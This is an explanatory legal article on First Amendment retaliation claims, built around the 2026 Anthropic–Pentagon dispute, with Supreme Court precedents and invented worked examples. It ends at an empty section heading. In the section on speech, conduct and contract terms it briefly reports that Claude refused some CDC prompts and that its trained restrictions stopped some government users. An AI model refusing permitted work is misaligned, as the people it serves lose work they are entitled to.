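# Government retaliation against companies for their public positions on AI safety: the law, the precedents and the chilling-effect argument

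## What counts as government retaliation against a company?

In February 2026 the US government barred Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, from federal work. The Pentagon (the Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025) wanted to use Claude for anything the law allows, and Anthropic had refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic sued, arguing that officials had punished it for its public views on AI safety. The government replied that it had excluded the company over a contract term. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted Anthropic's account in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted the government's account in September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States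 Department of War* (2026).

In First Amendment law, retaliation is a penalty that a government imposes because of something a person or company lawfully said. A company that defrauds its investors therefore has no retaliation claim when a regulator fines it for the false statements. The penalty must also be more than a trivial slight. AEI's *Anthropic and First Amendment Retaliation*, a think-tank commentary, explains that the Supreme Court requires a "material" action, one that would "chill a person of ordinary firmness" in the speaker's position. A penalty imposed for a reason other than the speech is not retaliation, even if it is harsh, clumsy or illegal on other grounds.

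The same act can be lawful or unlawful depending on the government's reason for it. An agency may let a contract lapse because a rival is cheaper. Whether it may do so purely to silence a critic should be an easy question, but when Judge Lin asked in San Francisco about a contract ended solely to stop criticism of the President, the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no. The lawyer did not want to rule out an argument in some future case, though Lin thought that argument was already foreclosed.

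A chilling effect occurs when people hold back lawful speech because they fear a penalty, whether the government has penalised them or someone else. In the San Francisco case, 38 employees of major AI companies warned of a chill on "professional debate" about the technology, and trade associations wrote that their members feared similar treatment without findings or process. After the Washington ruling, Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggested that contractors might become more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. These are fears and forecasts, not counts of withheld speech, which are much harder to obtain.

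The speech at issue is a company's safety position, meaning its public stance on the risks of AI, limits on AI's use or AI regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stated one in a January 2026 essay that called for limits on AI-powered surveillance and weapons in democracies. A rival that argued for fewer limits would also be stating a safety position, and the First Amendment would protect that speech equally if the government disliked it.

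### Whom the First Amendment binds

The First Amendment restrains only government. Its text mentions Congress, and the courts have applied it to the rest of the federal government and to states and cities. A cloud provider that drops an AI company because it dislikes the chief executive's essays breaks no constitutional rule. That changes when officials are behind the private decision. On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that every company doing business with the military must end all commercial activity with Anthropic. A contractor that complied would have been a private firm acting on a government order.

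Companies have their own speech rights. In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that stopped corporations from spending money to influence most referendums. In *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), it struck down federal limits on independent corporate spending on political messages at election time. Even the Washington judges who ruled against Anthropic wrote that the First Amendment "squarely protects" the company's advocacy on the safe use of AI, in a passage reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

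### What a government can do to a company

Officials who want to penalise a company can usually use powers they already hold for other purposes, without a new law. The more a company needs from the government, the more exposed it is.

| Lever | What officials can do | Exposure of an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Cancel, decline to renew, or shut the company out of bidding | High where the company sells to agencies or to their contractors |
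| Public blacklisting | Label the company a danger and tell others to avoid it | High, because business customers also sell to the government |
| Investigations | Demand documents and testimony, then sue | Considerable for any company with millions of users |
| Export permits | Refuse or delay sales abroad | Mostly indirect, through the advanced chips that AI needs |
| Merger review | Delay or oppose a deal | Occasional, when the company buys a rival or sells itself |
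| Licences | Refuse or revoke permission to operate | Lower than for a broadcaster or a bank, which cannot operate without one |
| Taxes | Open an audit or withdraw an exemption | Lower than for a university or charity that depends on its exemption |

A company suffers most when the government both withdraws its contracts and blacklists it. Anthropic's own agreement with the Pentagon, awarded in July 2025, was worth up to $200 million over two years. The company told the San Francisco court that the full set of measures would cost it "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026, at least ten times the ceiling of that agreement. Most of the loss would come from other customers. Firms that build a general-purpose model into products they sell to government agencies must consider whether the model now endangers those sales. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with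 such concerns. One partner switched to a competing model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

Anthropic produced the estimates itself for a lawsuit. In response, the government cited reports that the company's revenue had grown between April and June. Judge Lin gave those reports little weight because she had already suspended the measures by then, so the growth could not show what the measures would have done.

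Hegseth also warned that he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government require companies to supply what it needs for national defence. Anthropic would then have had to provide Claude without the two limits. Few industries face threats of both exclusion and compulsion from the same customer, but AI developers do because the military regards their models as both valuable and hard to inspect.

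### Speech, conduct and contract terms

A company can act on its safety position by speaking publicly, changing how its product works, or refusing certain contract terms. The law treats these actions differently, but they are easy to confuse because they usually come from the same beliefs and often happen in the same week.

Suppose a company called Saltmarsh sells the Navy software that identifies ships in satellite images. Its engineers discover that the software often mistakes fishing boats for patrol craft at night. On Monday the chief executive publishes an article arguing that no navy should rely on software alone to decide whether to fire on a ship. The same day, Saltmarsh releases a version that does not identify ships in night images, and its lawyers return the draft renewal contract with "any lawful use" replaced by "not for targeting". On Friday the Navy cancels the contract. The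 Navy Secretary calls Saltmarsh a preachy company that nobody can rely on and orders every shipyard to stop buying from it.

The article is speech, and if Saltmarsh lost the contract because of it, Saltmarsh has a retaliation claim. The new version is conduct. The Navy paid for software that works at night, no longer has it, and would have the same complaint if the chief executive had written nothing. The crossed-out phrase is a contract term, and a customer that cannot get the terms it wants may buy from another company. The words "nobody can rely on" might refer to any of the three.

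Comparisons with competitors would help to separate the causes. If a competitor published an equally sharp article, accepted the Navy's wording and kept its contract, Saltmarsh probably lost its own contract over the wording. If another competitor quietly refused the wording and lost only its contract, the order to the shipyards starts to look like retaliation for the article. Real disputes seldom offer such close comparisons, so judges have to work from the timing, what officials wrote and whether the penalty fits the reason they gave.

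In *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (Dorf on Law, 2026), the law professor Michael Dorf argued for a firm distinction between refusing and speaking. He imagined a company that sells humane traps to the National Park Service for relocating wolves, but will not agree to "any lawful use" because it suspects that the Service means to kill the wolves. If the government penalises the company, Dorf wrote, it has certainly retaliated, but for a refusal to take part. People who refuse on principle usually explain why, yet "the refusal itself is not speech". He noted that employers who objected to covering contraception in their health insurance relied chiefly on a religious-freedom statute and not on freedom of speech.

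Dorf acknowledged two possible responses to his own argument. First, the Supreme Court has held that the government may not force a business to create custom expression, and a language model is in some sense built out of expression, so a demand to alter one might raise a speech claim. He did not say whether such a claim would succeed. He was more confident in the second response, that even if a refusal is not speech, officials might punish a company for what it said alongside the refusal. He read President Trump's phrase "WOKE COMPANY" as close to an admission of that motive.

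The courts in the Anthropic case disagreed about whether the company's speech caused the government to act against it. Judge Lin rejected the government's argument that the dispute involved only a negotiation and no speech. She found that Anthropic spoke on a matter of public concern when it told the Pentagon and the public about its limits and gave practical and moral reasons for them. The D.C. Circuit majority also treated the company's advocacy as protected, but found that the term Anthropic refused, rather than its advocacy, had led to the exclusion. The dissenting judge thought the statute did not authorise the exclusion and never reached the speech question.

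With AI, the boundary between conduct and contract terms is partly technical. Anthropic shapes what Claude does by training it to decline certain tasks and by running safeguards on the commercial version that can detect and sometimes block harmful use. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version, found that it refused some prompts, for reasons unrelated to anyone's public statements. Anthropic also has customers agree to a usage policy, which contained the limits on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Judge Lin described that policy as purely contractual because Anthropic could not enforce it technically and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. The D.C. Circuit majority put more weight on the training, observing that Anthropic does write restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what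 government users asked.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, conceded that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. His concern, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), was the uncertainty that follows when a supplier of critical military software "reserves control over lawful military uses". This part of the government's case does not depend on anyone's dislike of Anthropic's opinions, since a buyer could have the same concern about a supplier that had never stated its views publicly. But it explains a decision to stop buying better than it explains an order that shipyards, or anyone else, stop buying too.

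### When criticism becomes a penalty

Officials may criticise companies. If a cabinet secretary calls a company arrogant, unpatriotic or wrong, the company has no First Amendment claim, even if the remark hurts its share price. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court said that officials may argue forcefully against views they dislike but may not use state power to punish or suppress them. Threatening to use that power can also violate the First Amendment.

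Hegseth's post of 27 February criticized Anthropic for "corporate virtue-signaling" and penalized it with an order forbidding military contractors "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The criticism is an opinion, but it can still matter in court as evidence of why the order followed. Judges differ on how much. Judge Lin relied heavily on such remarks, while the Washington majority, in the extract in Reason, wrote that such remarks seldom offer "a sound basis for judging the lawfulness of federal executive action".

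Blacklisting is hard to classify because the penalty consists partly of words, but older cases about fair procedure give some help. In *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971) the Supreme Court considered a law that let officials post the names of "excessive" drinkers and barred others from selling them liquor. The posting disgraced people and also changed what they could legally buy, so they were entitled to a fair process. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit reasoned in the same way about Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company", because the listing made it ineligible for certain government contracts. Neither was a free-speech case, but the reasoning carries over, because an official label is more than criticism once the law attaches a consequence to it. The Pentagon's supply chain risk designation plainly has such a consequence, since it is a formal finding that lets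 the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems on security grounds.

Changing suppliers is one of the milder steps a government can take against a company. Lin wrote in March that "everyone, including Anthropic, agrees" that the Pentagon may stop using Claude and find a vendor who accepts its terms (*Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*). Her case concerned the measures that went further.

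### The stages of a lawsuit

A court victory means different things at different stages of a case. A preliminary injunction halts an action while the case is being decided. In ruling on one, the judge predicts who is likely to win and considers what harm waiting would do. In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) ordered federal agencies not to carry out the President's directive to stop using Anthropic's technology. The order restored the situation as it stood on 27 February, before the announcements, and left the Pentagon free to change suppliers by lawful means.

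A judge grants summary judgment, a final ruling without a trial, when no material fact is in dispute. The judge must read the evidence as favourably as possible to the side opposing the request, so winning at this stage is harder than winning a preliminary injunction. Both sides asked for summary judgment in San Francisco, and in August Lin granted it to Anthropic on most of its claims.

The Washington case concerned Section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, under which the Pentagon had also excluded Anthropic. Challenges under that law go directly to the D.C. Circuit. Lin ruled on a different statute, Section 3252, so both decisions can stand without either court having overruled the other. The appeals court first declined to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v.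 United States Department of War*, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military supply during an armed conflict. It heard argument in May and ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September.

A party that loses before a three-judge panel can ask for rehearing en banc, in which all the active judges of the appeals court reconsider the decision. Courts seldom agree. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case.

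## What must a company prove to win a retaliation claim?

A company that sues for retaliation must prove that it engaged in speech protected by the First Amendment, that the government then did something that would deter "a person of ordinary firmness" from speaking again, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the government's action. Even if the company proves all three, the government can escape liability by showing that it would have acted the same way had the company kept quiet.

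The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California took this version of the test from a 2016 appeals court decision about an Arizona students' association. The state's university regents had stopped collecting the association's fees after it campaigned for a ballot measure on education funding. Other courts word the test a little differently but look for the same things.

The First Amendment protects most of what a company says about public policy. It does not cover fraud or genuine threats, but it usually protects an honest factual mistake in a newspaper article. A company's bargaining with the government can also count as speech. In *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), the Supreme Court treated a union's bargaining with a state over pay and benefits as speech on a matter of public concern (a subject of interest to the public at large) because so much public money depended on the result.

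Product design is harder to classify. FIRE (2026), a free-speech group, argued in a brief supporting Anthropic that a developer expresses its own values when it decides what its model will say, analyse and refuse. On that view, a company that silently declined to remove a safeguard would still have engaged in protected speech. Judge Lin did not need to decide that question, because Anthropic had explained its refusal.

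The deterrence requirement is objective, so a company that kept giving interviews after losing its contracts can still sue if the loss might have stopped a speaker of ordinary determination. Losing a contract, a licence or a tax exemption will normally be enough, but a formal reprimand may not be. In *Houston Community College System v. Wilson* (2022), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a claim by an elected college trustee whose fellow trustees had censured him.

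Most of the argument in these cases is about motive. The company must show that its speech made a real contribution to the government's decision, but not that it was the only reason or even the main one. Because this bar is fairly low, the government's reply matters a great deal.

### The same-decision defence

The basic rules for retaliation claims come from two disputes over teachers' jobs. Robert Sindermann taught in the Texas state colleges for ten years, the last four at Odessa Junior College on one-year contracts. As president of a teachers' association, he testified before committees of the legislature, and he sided with a group that wanted Odessa to become a four-year college, a change its Board of Regents opposed. In 1969 the regents let his contract run out. They issued a press release accusing him of insubordination but gave him no official reasons and no hearing. The trial judge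 dismissed his lawsuit because he had no tenure and therefore no right to another year's work.

In *Perry v. Sindermann* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a college teacher's lack of tenure did not defeat his free speech claim. A government may refuse somebody a benefit for any number of reasons, but not because of the person's protected speech. Otherwise officials could use the penalty to obtain a silence that they had no power to order. The Court had already applied this principle to tax exemptions, unemployment benefits and welfare payments, so it is not limited to jobs. The government therefore cannot defeat a company's retaliation claim by arguing that nobody is entitled to a government contract. The justices did not decide whether the college's regents had actually retaliated, and they sent the case back to the lower court to determine that.

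*Perry* left open what should happen when officials have both a bad reason and a good one. That question arose in the case of Fred Doyle, a teacher in Ohio. He had quarrelled with another teacher, who slapped him; argued with cafeteria staff over how much spaghetti they gave him; sworn at students; and made an obscene gesture at two girls. In February 1971 he called a Cincinnati radio station and described a memo about how teachers should dress, which the station reported as news. About a month later the superintendent recommended that the school board not rehire him. When Doyle asked why, the superintendent sent a letter complaining of "a notable lack of tact" and citing the obscene gesture and the call to the radio station.

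In *Mt. Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle* (1977), the lower courts had ordered a school board to take back Doyle, a teacher, with lost pay because his call to a radio station had played a substantial part in its decision to let him go. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reasoning. If courts asked only whether speech had played a part, some employees would be better off for having spoken. A teacher who expected a bad review could call a radio station the week before and become very hard to dismiss. The justices wanted the speaker to end up neither worse nor better off than if he had said nothing.

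They therefore split the burden of proof. Doyle had to show that the call was protected and that it had motivated the board. If he did, the board could use the same-decision defence by showing "by a preponderance of the evidence", meaning more likely than not, that it would have refused to rehire him even if he had not made the call. Doyle's case went back to the lower courts under the new rule, and he eventually lost.

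For this defence to succeed, officials must show that they would have reached the same decision anyway. Judge Lin quoted an earlier appeals court decision on this point: it is "insufficient to show merely that it could have". Otherwise the defence would succeed nearly every time the government could cancel a contract at will. Evidence that the government already had a reason to act helps its defence, but evidence that it was already acting on that reason helps much more.

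Officials sometimes meet this standard even when they have been openly hostile. In 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against federal employees' unions that had challenged an executive order. Talking points issued with the order contained hostile remarks about the unions. But the order itself did not, and it had a legitimate national security basis, so the court concluded that the President would have issued it anyway.

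*Hartman v. Moore* (2006) is closer to the situation of an AI company, because it began with an executive who criticised a federal customer. William Moore ran Recognition Equipment, which made machines that read several lines of an address. In the 1980s the Postal Service preferred nine-digit postcodes, which simpler machines could read from a single line. Moore lobbied Congress against the plan. Postal inspectors then investigated him and his company, and a federal prosecutor charged them in 1988. After six weeks of trial, the judge acquitted them for lack of evidence before the defence presented its case. Moore sued the inspectors.

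The Supreme Court used Moore's case to add a requirement. Someone who claims that officials brought about a criminal prosecution in retaliation must prove that there was no probable cause, meaning no reasonable basis, for the charges. The Court reasoned that the inspectors may have resented Moore, but a prosecutor decided to charge him, and courts presume that prosecutors act for proper reasons. Proving that there was no probable cause helps to connect the inspectors' resentment with the prosecutor's decision. The Court also stated the causal rule more bluntly than it had in *Mt. Healthy*, saying that a bad motive does not violate the First Amendment if it made no difference to the outcome.

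*Nieves v. Bartlett* (2019) extended the requirement to arrests. Two Alaska state troopers arrested Russell Bartlett at a winter sports festival after a confrontation, and Bartlett claimed that one of them then taunted him for having refused to talk earlier. He lost because the troopers had probable cause. The Court allowed one exception, for cases where objective evidence shows that officers do not usually arrest people who do the same thing without the speech. Its example was a vocal critic of the police who is arrested for jaywalking at a junction where jaywalking is common.

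For a company that has lost a contract, *Hartman* and *Nieves* add little beyond the requirement that the retaliatory motive made the difference, because the government doesn't need probable cause to stop buying something. A company facing criminal charges has a much harder case to make, because most large companies have done something that would give a prosecutor a reasonable basis for a charge. It is less clear how far the probable-cause rule applies outside criminal cases. In 2019 the Eleventh Circuit applied it to a civil lawsuit that a Florida town had brought against one of its critics, which suggests that a company sued by regulators might have to meet it too.

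### When the government is the customer

Courts give governments more latitude when they employ people or buy things. Any employer has to get work done, and some speech by staff interferes with that. The resulting test, Pickering balancing, is more lenient towards the government than the ordinary test, because officials who acted because of someone's speech may still win if the government's needs outweigh the speaker's interest.

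Marvin Pickering taught at a public high school in Illinois. In 1964, after local voters twice rejected tax increases for the schools, he wrote a letter to the newspaper attacking the school board's handling of earlier bond issues and its spending on athletics. The board found that several of his statements were false and that the letter had harmed the running of the schools, and it dismissed him.

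In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court said that courts must balance a teacher's interest, as a citizen, in commenting on matters of public concern against the state's interest, as an employer, in running its services efficiently. The Court found no actual harm to the schools. The board had offered no evidence of any, and readers other than the board had met Pickering's letter with "massive apathy and total disbelief". Pickering did not work closely with the people he had criticised, his errors concerned published figures and the board could easily have corrected them, and nothing suggested that he taught any worse. The Court ruled in his favour despite his errors.

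A footnote in the opinion is more helpful to governments. In it, the justices imagined jobs where confidentiality mattered so much that even an accurate public statement might justify dismissal, or where criticism would ruin a close working relationship, but they declined to say how they would decide such a case. A military customer can argue that its most sensitive suppliers are in a similar position.

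The speech must also address a matter of public concern. In *Connick v. Myers* (1983), an assistant prosecutor in New Orleans who was unhappy about a transfer was fired after circulating a questionnaire about morale and office policy. The Supreme Court regarded nearly all of it as a private workplace grievance and upheld her dismissal. A company's complaint that an agency pays invoices late would probably also count as a private grievance, but an article about whether the agency should use AI to choose military targets would clearly address a public concern.

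Until 1996 it was unclear whether any of this applied to businesses. FIRE's *Bd. of County Comm'rs v. Umbehr*, a short case summary, reports that three federal appeals courts had recognised a contractor's right not to lose work over speech and two had rejected it. The Supreme Court settled the disagreement in two decisions on the same day.

Keen Umbehr hauled trash for Wabaunsee County, Kansas, and was one of the county commissioners' most persistent critics. He spoke at their meetings and wrote letters and newspaper columns about landfill fees, the cost of obtaining public documents and what he saw as wasted taxpayers' money. He accused them of breaking the state's open meetings law, and they later signed a court-approved settlement that supported his accusation. He ran for a seat on the board and lost. In 1990 the three commissioners voted two to one to end his contract, but a technical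 mistake blocked the termination. They succeeded in 1991.

In *Board of County Commissioners, Wabaunsee County, Kansas v. Umbehr* (1996), a seven-justice majority of the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the First Amendment protected Umbehr, a county contractor, and that courts should use Pickering balancing to decide how far that protection extends. Umbehr first had to show that his speech on a matter of public concern had motivated the commissioners to end his contract. It was not enough that he had criticised them before they acted. The commissioners could then win by proving that they would have ended the contract anyway, given what they knew and believed at the time, or by showing that the county's legitimate interests as a customer outweighed his interest in speaking.

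Both sides argued that contractors differ from employees, but they drew opposite conclusions. The commissioners said that a government cannot supervise a contractor's daily work, so it must be able to trust the contractor and end the relationship if that trust fails. Umbehr replied that a trash hauler does not share an office with the people he criticises, and that nobody would mistake his opinions for the county's. According to the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, the majority thought both arguments had some force and that judges could consider them within the existing test. It told judges to defer to the government's reasonable view of its own needs, including its need to manage services without constant court supervision.

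That deference has a limit that matters to any company that has lost more than a contract. The majority distinguished contractual power, which a government uses when it hires and buys, from sovereign power, which it uses when it regulates or punishes people as citizens. If the county had used sovereign power against Umbehr over his political speech, it would have had to show that its action was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, a test governments seldom pass. Judge Lin relied on the same distinction when she refused to apply Pickering balancing to the measures against Anthropic, though she added that the company would have won under either test.

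The companion case concerned O'Hare Truck Service, a towing company near Chicago that had been on the city of Northlake's towing list since 1965. When the police needed a tow, they called the next company on the list, and the city's policy was to remove a company only for good cause. In 1993 the mayor's campaign committee asked the owner, John Gratzianna, for a contribution. He refused, supported the mayor's opponent and put up the opponent's posters at his business. Soon afterwards the city took O'Hare off the list. The case had not reached trial, so the justices assumed that Gratzianna's account was true.

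In *O'Hare Truck Service v. City of Northlake* (1996), the Court held that a city may not punish a contractor for its political allegiance. If officials simply demand political loyalty, lower courts may not need to apply the Pickering balancing test, unless loyalty is a reasonable requirement for the work. If the case mixes the contractor's speech with its political allegiance, they must apply the test. The Court left them to decide which kind of case this was. It added that a city may keep a supplier because it is reliable, or drop one to encourage competition, as long as the stated reason is not a pretext.

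Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, dissented in both cases. He argued that governments had always favoured their friends when awarding contracts, and that legislatures had already dealt with the abuses through detailed procurement laws, which could distinguish large contracts from small ones and urgent purchases from routine ones. A constitutional rule could not make those distinctions, and it would lead to lawsuits because nobody would know what it required until a court had ruled. He also doubted that contractors needed the protection, because a dismissed employee loses a livelihood, while a public contractor is usually a corporation with other customers. The majority answered that it had no evidence of a surge in lawsuits, and that a long history of covert and sometimes illegal favouritism did not make the practice constitutional. But Scalia's argument that contractors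 depend less on the government fits a large AI company better than it fitted Umbehr.

The majority in Umbehr's case expressly declined to decide whether a company that has bid or applied for a government contract can sue when officials turn it down because of its speech, since Umbehr already had a business relationship with the county. Appeals courts have since disagreed. The Third Circuit rejected such a claim in *McClintock v. Eichelberger* (1999) because the company had no existing relationship with the government. The Fifth Circuit allowed one in *Oscar Renda Contracting v. City of Lubbock* (2006), in which a construction company said that the city had rejected its bid, the lowest submitted, because it had once sued another public body. An AI start-up that publishes a critical report before its first sale to the government may therefore have a claim in Texas but not in Pennsylvania.

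### Pressure through third parties

Officials can retaliate against a company indirectly by pressuring its insurer, bank, distributor or customers. The company then has to prove that the government was responsible for harm caused by a private business.

*Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) is the starting point. A Rhode Island commission created to encourage "morality in youth" sent book and magazine distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for readers under eighteen. It reminded them that it could recommend prosecution and told them that the police had copies of the lists. A police officer usually visited soon afterwards to ask what the distributor had done. The commission could not ban a book or charge anyone with a crime, but a major wholesaler stopped ordering the listed titles and returned its unsold copies. Four publishers sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them. Despite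 the commission's lack of formal power, the Court focused on how a sensible distributor would understand the notices. It also let the publishers sue even though the threats had gone to distributors.

The Court returned to the subject in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo headed the New York agency that supervises banks and insurance companies. In 2017 the agency began investigating insurance policies that the NRA, a gun-rights group, endorsed for its members. The policies broke state law in some respects, for instance by covering losses from the intentional criminal use of a gun. After a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida, in February 2018, Vullo met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's. According to the NRA, she told them the agency would overlook unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. In April she published letters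 urging banks and insurers to consider the reputational risk of doing business with the NRA. Lloyd's and two other firms together paid more than $13 million in fines and agreed to stop providing NRA-endorsed policies in the state, including lawful ones.

The justices unanimously held that these allegations, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment. Vullo could pursue real breaches of insurance law, but she could not threaten enforcement to make insurers punish the NRA for its advocacy. To distinguish threats from persuasion, the Court considered the official's word choice and tone, her power over the recipient, how the recipient understood the message, and whether she had mentioned any consequences for refusing. Judge Lin later read the decision to mean that officials cannot defend themselves by saying that they interfered only with "business practices and relationships" and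 not with speech.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed with the result but suggested that the case might be better understood as ordinary retaliation. Vullo had allegedly punished the NRA for speaking without preventing it from speaking, whereas the Rhode Island commission had kept books out of shops. If Jackson was right, a plaintiff in the NRA's position would have to prove motive and face the same-decision defence, which would be quite strong for a regulator that could point to genuine violations.

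The victory did not bring the NRA any money from Vullo. When the case returned to the Second Circuit, the judges dismissed the claim against her in July 2025 under qualified immunity, which protects individual officials from damages unless earlier decisions had already made clear that their conduct was unlawful. In their view, no decision before 2018 had clearly established that pressuring an insurer over its business dealings could violate a customer's freedom of speech. An official who did the same thing today would find that argument harder to make, because *Vullo* is now a precedent.

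A month after *Vullo*, *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) showed how difficult it can be to bring these claims at all. Two states and five social media users complained that the White House, federal health officials and the FBI, among others, had pressed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Court ruled 6–3 that they lacked standing because they had not shown the kind of personal injury that entitles somebody to sue. The platforms had their own reasons for removing posts and had started doing so before many of their conversations with officials. The users could not connect a particular official's demand with a particular platform's decision about their own posts, or show that the same thing was likely to happen to them again. The Court did not decide whether the officials had gone beyond persuasion to coercion.

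Under *Murthy*, a company whose customers leave after private conversations with officials will have trouble tracing its loss to the government, since each customer may have had commercial reasons to leave. Tracing the loss is much easier when a cabinet secretary publicly orders customers to go, as Hegseth did when he ordered military contractors to drop Anthropic.

### A worked example

Larkfield, an invented company, sells software to a county to help its ambulance dispatchers decide which emergency call to answer first. The contract has forty months left at $250,000 a month, or $10 million in total, and the county may cancel it at any time without giving a reason. On 3 June, Larkfield's founder writes in an article in the local newspaper that the county has cut the number of human dispatchers because it trusts the software too much, and that somebody will die as a result. On 10 June, the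 county cancels the contract. Suppose the county's records contain one of these two sets of documents.

| Date | File with earlier complaints | File that cites the article |
|---|---|---|
| 12 February | An audit finds 31 hours of outages in three months; the contract allows 8 | An audit finds 3 hours of outages |
| 20 March | The county gives Larkfield 60 days to fix the fault | The county asks Larkfield for a price to cover a second district |
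| 27 May | After 19 more hours of outages, the contract manager recommends cancelling | Nothing |
| 4 June | The director emails a deputy: "Saw the article. That makes the decision easier." | The director emails the contract manager: "After that article I want them gone. Find me a clause." |
| 10 June | The cancellation letter cites the outages | The cancellation letter cites "loss of confidence after your public statements" |

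The first steps are the same whichever file exists. The article is protected speech, and the safety of ambulance dispatch is a matter of public concern. The prospect of losing $10 million would deter most suppliers from publishing another such article. Under *Perry*, the county's power to cancel without giving a reason is no defense.

Larkfield might still prove motive despite the earlier complaints on file, because the county acted within a week and the director obviously had the article in mind. But the county has a strong same-decision defence. Its deadline for repairs expired on 19 May, and the contract manager recommended cancelling a week before the article appeared. The director's email suggests that the article made the county more comfortable with an existing decision, and the justices in *Mt. Healthy* said that an employer does not lose its case merely because protected conduct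 makes it more certain of its decision. Larkfield's best hope is to find another supplier that the county kept despite a worse record. If the county had put up with fifty hours of outages from the company that runs its ambulance radios, a judge might doubt that it would have cancelled Larkfield's contract over fewer hours had the article not appeared.

The result is different for the file that cites the article. The director's email and the letter are direct evidence of motive, and the cancellation clause shows only that the county could have cancelled without the article. Nobody had complained about three hours of outages. The county would have to rely on Pickering balancing and argue that the article had damaged the ambulance service.

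That argument could succeed if dispatchers had read the article, begun to ignore the software and taken longer to send ambulances. The county would then have a real operational problem, and the court would owe some deference to its judgement about how to solve it. But Larkfield would probably win, because nobody wrote of any such problem at the time. If the county can offer only the director's anger, it is in much the same position as the board that dismissed Pickering, which had treated criticism of its own members as harm to the schools.

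Larkfield would recover less if the county later found another reason that would have led it to cancel. Suppose that in August the county discovers that Larkfield had been concealing outages, and can prove that it would have canceled in October because of this. The discovery would not excuse the decision the county made in June for a different reason, but under the *Umbehr* ruling it would reduce the damages. Larkfield would have lost four months of payments, worth $1 million, instead of forty months, worth $10 million. A court would also subtract the costs Larkfield saved by not doing the work, and might take account of any replacement contracts. Umbehr's opponents could point to such contracts because he had signed new agreements with five of the six cities he had served.

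Finally, suppose that the county had also told every hospital in the area to stop dealing with Larkfield. That order would have nothing to do with managing the ambulance contract. A court that followed the reasoning in *Umbehr* would treat the order as an exercise of sovereign power, and the county could not rely on *Pickering* balancing to defend it, even if the outages fully justified cancelling the contract.

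### The evidence that decides cases

Officials rarely put a retaliatory motive in writing, so companies usually have to prove it from circumstances. The most common evidence is timing. A penalty looks suspicious if it comes the day after an interview, but generally not if it comes two years later. Timing is weaker evidence when a company speaks constantly. Umbehr had criticised the commissioners throughout his contract, so anything they did to him was bound to follow some criticism. Timing can also favour the government. If a company has held the same public views for years and officials act only after it rejects a contract term, they can say that the rejection was what changed, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic.

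Officials' own words can be stronger evidence, especially when they appear in the decision itself. The superintendent's letter to Doyle named the radio call, so the Supreme Court readily found that the call had motivated the board. Hostile remarks made elsewhere carry less weight, as in the federal employees' unions' case. Calvert (2026), in *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks*, thought that Hegseth and Trump had damaged their own case by attacking Anthropic on social media when they could simply have ended its contract. That is probably right as a matter of litigation, and it also means that retaliation is much harder to prove when an official is discreet and gives a routine reason for the decision.

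Departures from normal procedure can help to reveal a hidden retaliatory motive. In *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977), a dispute about race and land use, the Supreme Court listed unusual procedure among the signs of a hidden motive. Northlake allegedly ignored its policy of removing towing companies only for cause when it removed O'Hare. The Odessa regents told the press their complaints about Sindermann but gave him no official explanation. If an agency skips its usual warning letter, or announces a penalty before anyone has written the analysis meant to justify it, a court may infer that the stated reason was not the real one. Urgency can be an innocent explanation, particularly in military matters, but the agency needs some evidence of it.

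Comparisons with similar firms can help either side. The Mt. Healthy board declined to rehire nine other teachers at the same time as Doyle, which makes it easier to believe that he would have lost his job anyway. In *Gonzalez v. Trevino* (2024), a Texas councilwoman arrested for taking a petition at a council meeting searched ten years of local records and found nobody who had faced that charge for anything similar. The Supreme Court ruled that judges could consider her search even though she had not found a specific person who did the same thing without being arrested. A trash hauler or a software supplier can often look for comparable companies, but an AI developer may struggle to find one, because only a handful of firms sell the most capable models to the military, and the firm that criticised the military may also be the only one that refused its terms.

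## What happened when companies and organisations outside AI sued?

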